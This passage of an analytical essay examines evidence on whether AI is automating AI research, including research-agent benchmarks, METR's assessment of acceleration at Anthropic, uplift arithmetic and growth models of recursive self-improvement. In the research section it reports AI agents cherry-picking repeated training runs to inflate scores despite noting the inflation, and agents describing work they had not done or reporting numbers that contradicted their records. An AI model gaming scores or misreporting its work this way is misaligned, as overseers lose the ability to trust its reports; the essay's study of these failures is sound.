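Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. A model with a guessing rate of 59% would also give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, so more than a quarter of its answers would be false. A model with a rate of 4% would give about two wrong answers. This difference suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing if they choose to, so it is probably not a lasting barrier. But for at least some leading models, guessing is evidence against Mollick's view that the remaining gaps are no longer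 about simple errors.

### Original research

Research matters most to the forecasts, since a superhuman AI researcher would have to replace the best human researchers. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers score. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

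METR also rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but perhaps a design can meet METR's bar for competent work without being one its staff would want to run. Either way, the models improved a lot in a year on a task that people have to judge.

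Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a more demanding method. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, without access to the papers, and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' work. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments for each paper.

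The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The highest mark either paper received was 3 out of 4, for originality, and the agents proposed directions much like the human authors', so a shortage of ideas was not the main problem. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

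Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers to the question. Some experts also blamed the set-up and thought tighter controls on the agent would fix part of the failure, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article from the publisher of *Nature*. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool and saw nearly all the same faults. Hong found similar tendencies in models released since then.

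Results were worse in the natural sciences. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each, on research directions that scientists at US national laboratories had not yet published. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had listed for a good follow-up, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments caught their own fabrications, as Huxiu notes, so this fault seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

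*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, SDPO, lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after a correction for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none of it. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

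Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking ones that scored well. With 20 runs of a useless method, the best score will on average be nearly two standard deviations above the method's true score. Both models wrote in their notes that this would inflate their scores.

### The argument over verifiable tasks

A common explanation for this uneven record is that training works best on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can check quickly. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. If a model tries a programming problem 10,000 times and each check takes a minute, a thousand computers can finish the checks in ten minutes. An expert who needed half a day to judge each of 10,000 research proposals would take 5,000 working days, or about 20 years. The scores would also be unreliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS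 had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again, as Kirgis and colleagues recount.

Mathematical proofs and forecasts are both verifiable. A computer can check a proof, and developers can train models on forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended work. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that success on verifiable tasks is good evidence that AI will soon automate research.

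Verifiability can't be the full explanation, though. SDPO's advantage is a measurable score, and the models still failed to reach it. OpenAI's own figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. It should be relatively easy to check whether that software gives the right output quickly, so the complexity of a task apparently matters too.

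Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They argue that models lack certain mental skills, such as monitoring one's own thinking and switching flexibly between approaches, because training data consists mostly of visible behaviour, from which those skills are hard to infer. A published paper, for example, rarely records the dead ends its author pursued or when the author abandoned them. This explanation fits the agents that never changed course, but nobody has tested the proposed remedy, large neuroscience datasets, because those datasets do not exist yet.

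Others expect skill on verifiable tasks to carry over to other tasks. AI systems are also improving at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index score rose sixfold, and METR's ratings for evaluation design went up within a year. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The task involved many practical steps and had no single automatic score, although a simple app needs far less originality than a research paper.

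The gap can also widen even if progress on verifiable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. Suppose AI can do verifiable tasks of 80 hours and open-ended ones of 10, and both lengths double every four months. A year later the figures are 640 and 80. The gap has grown from 70 hours to 560, but open-ended work is still one year behind. Kapoor and colleagues' case against early automation depends on the delay growing, or at least being long, and two papers graded once cannot establish that.

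If AI could grade open-ended work well, developers could train models on the grades, which would provide a mechanism for the carry-over view. The evidence on whether AI can do this is mixed. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, AI reviewers never accepted the agents' papers and found many of the flaws that the human authors later pointed out. But the models Hong tested preferred their own work to better work by people, and the models METR tested were worse than people at scoring arguments.

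AI may be able to automate most AI research without much research taste. A system can change a training method, train a small model, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat this thousands of times. AI has already beaten human experts at several such tasks, including speeding up the training of small language models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, and Davidson concluded from the same report that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. If AI can speed up a leading company's research while the papers it writes still get rejected, writing good papers may matter less than it seems. But people at Anthropic still supply judgement, so their results with AI's help don't show how AI would do without that judgement. The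 repeated runs in Owen and Bye's test also show how easily an unsupervised search can select changes that scored well by luck.

Repeating these experiments could settle much of the dispute. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. If models with much longer time horizons still score 1 and 2 for the same reasons, that would support Kapoor and colleagues' view. If the original authors accept the newer models' work, and the models had no tools built specially to correct the known faults, that would support carry-over. The best evidence that checkable steps are enough would be a system that matched SDPO's full gain by automated trial and error but still failed METR's judgement tasks. If training with better graders taught agents to abandon dead ends, Mineault and colleagues' explanation would be much less convincing.

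## Measurements of AI speeding up research inside AI companies

Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI speeds up the development of better models, since companies publish little about how they build them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR look at its records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a shortened version of its assessment with Anthropic's redactions. The full version runs to about 100 pages, according to Park's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's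 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR called its access "unprecedented", but the team had to request each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free to analyse the data. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

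Most of METR's team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR was less sure that messier work had sped up as much.

"Twice as fast" means that the new rate of progress is double the old one. If an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the acceleration is 2, and the company makes two years' worth of its old progress in one. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the acceleration is the ratio of the logarithms of the new and old yearly growth factors. Something that used to triple every year would have to grow ninefold every year to progress twice as fast, because ln 9 / ln 3 = 2.

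### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it. Park reports that the AECI rose by about 15 points a year up to October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

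The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. It also omits uncertainty about how task difficulty is distributed. An index like this has no natural unit, so if the analyst assumes that the hardest tasks are spread further apart, the newest models score further ahead of the older ones and progress seems to have sped up more. Different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The problem is likely to get worse because the best models already pass most of the tasks in Anthropic's benchmarks, leaving fewer tasks to determine the top of the scale.

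The newer internal models make it less plausible that there was only a single jump, because they continue along the steeper line. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, was a defensible reading of the public data. A single jump can look like an acceleration. For example, if an index normally rises 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 10, that year's rise of 25 looks like an acceleration of 1.7, but the index rises only 15 points the next year.

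When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, so part of the later rise would only be scores catching up with ability. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores misleading and the Anthropic-only figure the better guide. The public data doesn't show which explanation is right. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

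*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, offers a different explanation for the whole pattern. The best ECI score across the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI also attributes the acceleration it found to these models. Almost all of the 2024 change came from OpenAI's models, and nobody credited coding agents for it, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may simply have been late to get the benefits of reasoning training.

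This is a good objection, and METR partly agrees with it, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't refute the objection, because OpenAI's has lasted two. If AI help can double a company's pace, OpenAI, which also relies heavily on coding agents, should have sped up a second time by now. There is no clear sign of this in the industry's best public score, which rose at a fairly steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. But public scores lag behind internal models, so a speedup that began in mid-2026 would barely show yet. The objection weakens the case that AI caused Anthropic's initial speedup, but it leaves open what is keeping the company at that pace now.

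### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This guess requires estimating how fast Anthropic would be improving its models in October 2026 if its staff had no AI, which nobody can observe. METR calls this the counterfactual growth rate. It can differ a lot from the historical rate because Anthropic has also hired people and bought chips since then.

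Park relays a made-up example in which a measure of capability used to double every year and now grows ninefold, but would have tripled without AI. Progress is then log 9 / log 2 ≈ 3.2 times as fast as before, but AI has made it only log 9 / log 3 = 2 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same reasoning applies to the real index, the AECI. If AI accounts for 80% of the 14 extra points a year, or about 11 points, the AECI would be rising by about 18 points a year without AI instead of 29. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.6, not 1.9. If AI accounted for only half of the extra points, the factor would be 1.3.

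Readers can follow only part of the reasoning behind the 80%. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR said it had "confidently" ruled out one obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the index's faster rise only if its own growth had sped up. If it had tripled every year both before and after that date, it would have added about the same number of points each year. METR had Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training and found that faster growth was not the cause. This finding covers only training compute, so it doesn't settle Tadepalli's suspicion that Anthropic gave researchers more compute for experiments.

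Hiring is another possible explanation for the speedup. One employee told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. METR's figure is therefore a judgement by people who saw more evidence than anyone else outside the company, and they call it substantially uncertain.

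The 80% also refers to one moment. METR expects AI's share of all the extra progress since October 2025 to be smaller, because other causes mattered more at the start and AI's contribution grew over the year.

So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. METR also found no bottleneck, in either data or compute, to further acceleration over about the next year. This finding matters most to the forecasts that others have based on the assessment.

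### What readers cannot check

Anthropic could redact anything non-public without METR's consent. METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. A table lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more chips), and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

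Outsiders can therefore confirm that scores for Claude models have been rising faster, but they cannot check the 80% figure or the claim about bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The missing evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. This is plausible, because a company that had learned how to double its pace would not want its competitors to learn how, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost any important number. METR kept control of its conclusions, so the headline estimate is its own. It also noted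 that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The assessment also has no conclusion about how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerated research.

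### Why doubling coding speed does not double progress

Much of the other evidence is about uplift, or how much faster AI makes people at their own work. Uplift can be large even when the pace of progress changes little.

Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-hour day coding and the rest reading, planning, meeting colleagues and interpreting results. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 hours, so the researcher gets 1.33 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the other five hours would remain, so output would only double.

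Research also needs compute for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model, called Cobb–Douglas, in which labour and compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, getting 1.33 times as much work from each researcher speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of √1.33, or about 1.15. The rest of overall progress comes from training models on more chips, which faster coding doesn't affect. If algorithms normally supply 60% of progress and added training compute supplies 40%, the overall pace rises to 0.6 × 1.15 + 0.4 = 1.09, so doubling coding speed would make the company's models improve only 9% faster.

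The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The 60% share lies within the range that Cotra's figures imply.

| What AI speeds up | Work done per researcher | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only, 2 times as fast | 1.33x | 1.15x | 1.09x |
| Coding only, instantaneous | 2x | 1.41x | 1.25x |
| All research work, 4 times as fast | 4x | 2x | 1.6x |
| All research work, 7 times as fast | 7x | 2.65x | 2x |
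| All research work, 12 times as fast | 12x | 3.46x | 2.5x |

Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace takes a sevenfold speedup (with a range of about four to nine) of everything researchers do, including thinking and talking to each other. She then raises the figure to perhaps ten, because researchers now use up the easy ideas faster, which makes good ideas harder to find.

The same effect makes uplift a poor guide to acceleration in another way. Suppose a company needs to double its research labour every year to keep progress steady, so that it employs the equivalent of 100 researchers, then 200, then 400. If AI doubles everyone's productivity once and then stops improving, the series becomes 200, 400, 800, which is the old series moved forward by a year. Progress speeds up for a while but then returns to its old pace, with the company no more than about a year ahead of where it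 would have been. For progress to stay at twice its old pace, uplift has to keep growing. That is why METR cares more about how quickly uplift is rising than about its level.

These models are crude. The uplift needed would be smaller if researchers can use AI to get more out of each experiment, for example by catching a bug before a week-long run, because compute would then hold them back less. It would be larger if the best experiments need huge amounts of compute. But by this calculation, anyone who accepts METR's guesses has to believe that AI must make Anthropic's researchers about four times as productive at everything to speed up progress by a factor of 1.6, and probably more by now because of the harder ideas.

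### Code output and automated tasks

Anthropic's own figures might show whether uplift is that large. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging code means adding it to the shared version that everyone uses. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. The company says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

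Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. He assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and that AI didn't help with anything else. In a Cobb–Douglas model of coding and other work, eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output per person. This is more than the twofold limit in the ten-hour day above because researchers can switch to projects that use more code when code takes less time to write.

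Kwa's estimate stays near 2.8 whether code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have no reason to write so much code, and the eightfold rise could not have happened. If code could easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, so part of the rise would come from longer hours of coding rather than greater speed.

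The estimate assumes that the new code is worth as much as the old. In METR's 2025 trial of coding tools, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's engineers now write 1.83 times as much code for the same work, a middle value, the real increase is 4.4-fold rather than eightfold, and the uplift is about 2.1. Engineers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an extra chart or a tool they need for one afternoon. Nate Rush, a lead author on METR's assessment, suggested in a comment on Kwa's draft that wordiness and low-value code might reduce the eightfold rise to about 2.5-fold. Kwa's method then gives an uplift of 1.6.

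Kwa answers that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025. Output per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. His central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5 times. Under the assumptions in the table above, that means the overall pace in the spring of 2026 was about 1.35 times the old one.

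That is noticeably lower than METR's estimate for October. The gap could be explained if AI improved a great deal over the summer, or if it helped with much besides coding, since Kwa counted only coding. If neither happened, AI is probably responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Anthropic described its speedup in April as well short of a doubling of its overall pace. Kwa saw no conflict with his own estimate, because he was measuring the effect on researchers, while Anthropic was measuring the effect on progress.

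Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and in May it succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*. Anthropic also tests how much faster each new model can make some training code run. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, which it published in June, days after filing to sell shares to the public.

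The speed test shows rapid improvement at a useful skill, but Anthropic's real training code can't have become 17 times as fast in that year. A speedup that large would have been like having 17 times as many chips, and engineers had presumably already removed most of the waste from code that costs so much to run.

Park writes that in September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated, and that in October it described a fall in junior hiring and a growing workload for its agents. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd, extrapolating the automation data, expects Claude to be leading research inside the company by mid-2027. But the share of tasks that AI does is hard to extrapolate, because the last few percentage points affect speed far more than the first fifty and probably contain the tasks that AI finds hardest. If AI does 90% of the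 work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the whole job goes 10 times as fast. At 95% it goes 20 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times.

### How fast people think they are

The simplest way to measure how much AI speeds up people's work is to ask them, but their answers can be badly wrong. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

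That result is now mainly of historical interest, since the tools are much better and people have learned to use them. METR's follow-up data, published in February 2026, suggested that AI sped programmers up. Those who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. Such trials become harder to run as the tools become more useful, and METR thought the true speedup was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and they held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand, which were likely the ones where AI helped most.

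In METR's (2026) survey, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. The gap between speed and value is roughly what one would expect if AI mostly makes it easier to do low-value tasks. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the effects were as large as respondents reported.

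Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have the same weakness, and they have had more influence. The company used one in its February 2026 risk report as part of its case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey gave little evidence either way, because its sample was too small and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had asked whether AI could fully automate research, and so overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed research up before then. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

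In this case Anthropic had wanted to show that its AI was not doing too much. Other surveys of its staff have produced very high figures. *wunan's Shortform* recounts that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. By the time of Mythos Preview in April, the figure was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Its author considered this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year.

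In October, Anthropic employees answered informal Slack polls by clicking emojis. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold uplift her model requires, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Respondents may have been thinking of the tasks they now give to AI rather than their whole working week.

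Exaggeration would matter less if it were constant. If staff always reported twice their true uplift, a rise from 4 to 12 would still mean that uplift had tripled in six months, and sustaining a faster pace requires growth of that kind. But the April and October figures come from different questions, and probably from different groups of people. A short monthly survey of the same employees, with the same question each time, would be much more informative and would cost Anthropic almost nothing.

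## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

For uplift to keep growing at that rate, each new model has to speed up the research behind the next one even more. This is called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for different things. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that some writers mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies in history, while others mean only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when there would be "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if a company adds no people or chips. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, call this a software intelligence explosion, because only the software improves.

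The intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted might not follow even if AI can improve itself, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### A growth equation for software

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of compute. If A doubles, the same result takes half the compute. Let R be the effort that goes into research. Then:

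growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Once AI does the research, R depends on A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

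growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. When A doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, which makes progress 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52 times as fast. Ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the pace by 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71. Together, these effects make progress 1.07 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long. The doubling times add up to 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + … ≈ 15 times the length of the first, so in the model the software becomes infinitely good after that much time.

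If λ is only 0.4, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.32 times as fast. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas more than cancels out that gain, so each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last. The software never stops improving, but the eleventh doubling takes twice as long as the first.

An explosion in this sense can be slow. Software that triples in efficiency every year doubles every 7.6 months, so the series of doublings would take 15 times 7.6 months, or more than nine years. If full automation immediately made progress five times as fast, the same series would take less than two years. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore models the initial speed-up from automating research separately from λ and β. It also models how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, because real software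 cannot improve infinitely. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, a thousandfold gain in efficiency (ten doublings) only doubles the speed of progress. If software could improve no further than that, progress would stop before it had sped up enough to look like an explosion. With β at 0.3, the same thousandfold gain makes progress eight times as fast.

### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody can measure λ and β separately, because software quality has no natural unit, but historical data can give their ratio. When software improves at a steady rate, growing research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore:

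r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Researchers call r the return to software research. Progress on fixed hardware accelerates if r is above 1. In the example above, r is 1.2.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the staff of leading AI companies by a factor of about 2.4, which gives an r of 1.07. The paper compares this with earlier figures from Eth and Davidson at Forethought and from two groups publishing with Epoch AI (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, and later Ho and Whitfill).

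| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

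Most of the central values are above 1, but the six rows are weaker evidence for an explosion than six independent estimates would be, because Davidson and Houlden and the earlier Forethought paper both draw heavily on Epoch's estimates. The underlying measurements also differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. If research effort triples every year, the first figure gives an r of 0.4 and the second an r of 2.1.

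A deeper problem is what to count as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff, but over the same years companies gave their staff far more compute for experiments. If some of the past progress came from that compute, adding AI researchers without adding chips won't reproduce that part, and the estimate of r is too high for predicting a software-only explosion.

### Whether experiments would run short of compute

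Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion.

The simplest way to include this is to split research effort into thinking and physical inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does so for technology in general, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because about 70% of research and development spending goes to labour. If physical inputs are fixed, only the thinking part grows with A, and the condition for acceleration becomes 0.7 × λ > β. In the worked example, 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.42, which is less than 0.5, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

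A fixed weight of this kind assumes that extra thinking always helps by the same proportion. How true that is depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies raise their compute per worker by σ%. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, like cooks and stoves, and the scarce one limits output however much there is of the other.

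The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming that the two matter equally at the start.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8x | 2.7x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100 times as much | 2.0x | 5.3x | 10x | 30x |
| Unlimited | 2x | 16x | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time, and the companies shifted heavily towards it, which gives a σ of 2.58. By that estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes and an intelligence explosion is possible.

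But experiments also need more compute as models grow. An experiment that tested an idea convincingly for GPT-2 may show little about a model trained on thousands of times more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to full scale, instead of its raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

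The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate also fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which implies complements rather than substitutes, although they describe the estimate as qualitatively the same in all their checks.

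Research could speed up a lot even if labour and compute are complements. With a σ of 0.8, the ceiling on research effort is 16 times its current level. The ceiling also depends on which input is scarce today. If labour has a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ceiling for a σ of 0.5 rises from 2x to 10x. Equal weights would be wrong for an AI company with today's chips and a single, slow researcher. With a σ of 0.5, they imply that hiring a thousand brilliant colleagues could at most double the company's progress, which is far too low. Companies' compute has tended to grow faster than their staff, so labour may well be the scarcer input now.

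Better researchers can also get more out of each experiment, by designing it more carefully or by learning from small models what will work in large ones. If AI becomes better than people at extrapolating from small experiments, a shortage of compute will limit research less as the software improves, an effect that Whitfill and Wu's model leaves out.

METR's finding that compute was not holding Anthropic back is consistent with most of these possibilities. At ten times the labour, the columns for σ = 0.8 and σ = 1 are nearly the same, and they diverge only when labour has grown far more than it has so far. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure what each team achieves. A less expensive option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

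Compute could also limit the loop when a company trains its next model. Many of the best ideas of the past decade help mainly in very large training runs. If that is true of future ideas, automated researchers could find many improvements that do little until the company has more chips. But human researchers may have found ideas that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger ones. Automated researchers on fixed hardware would have a reason to look for ideas that help without more compute.

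### Work that only people can do

The growth equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

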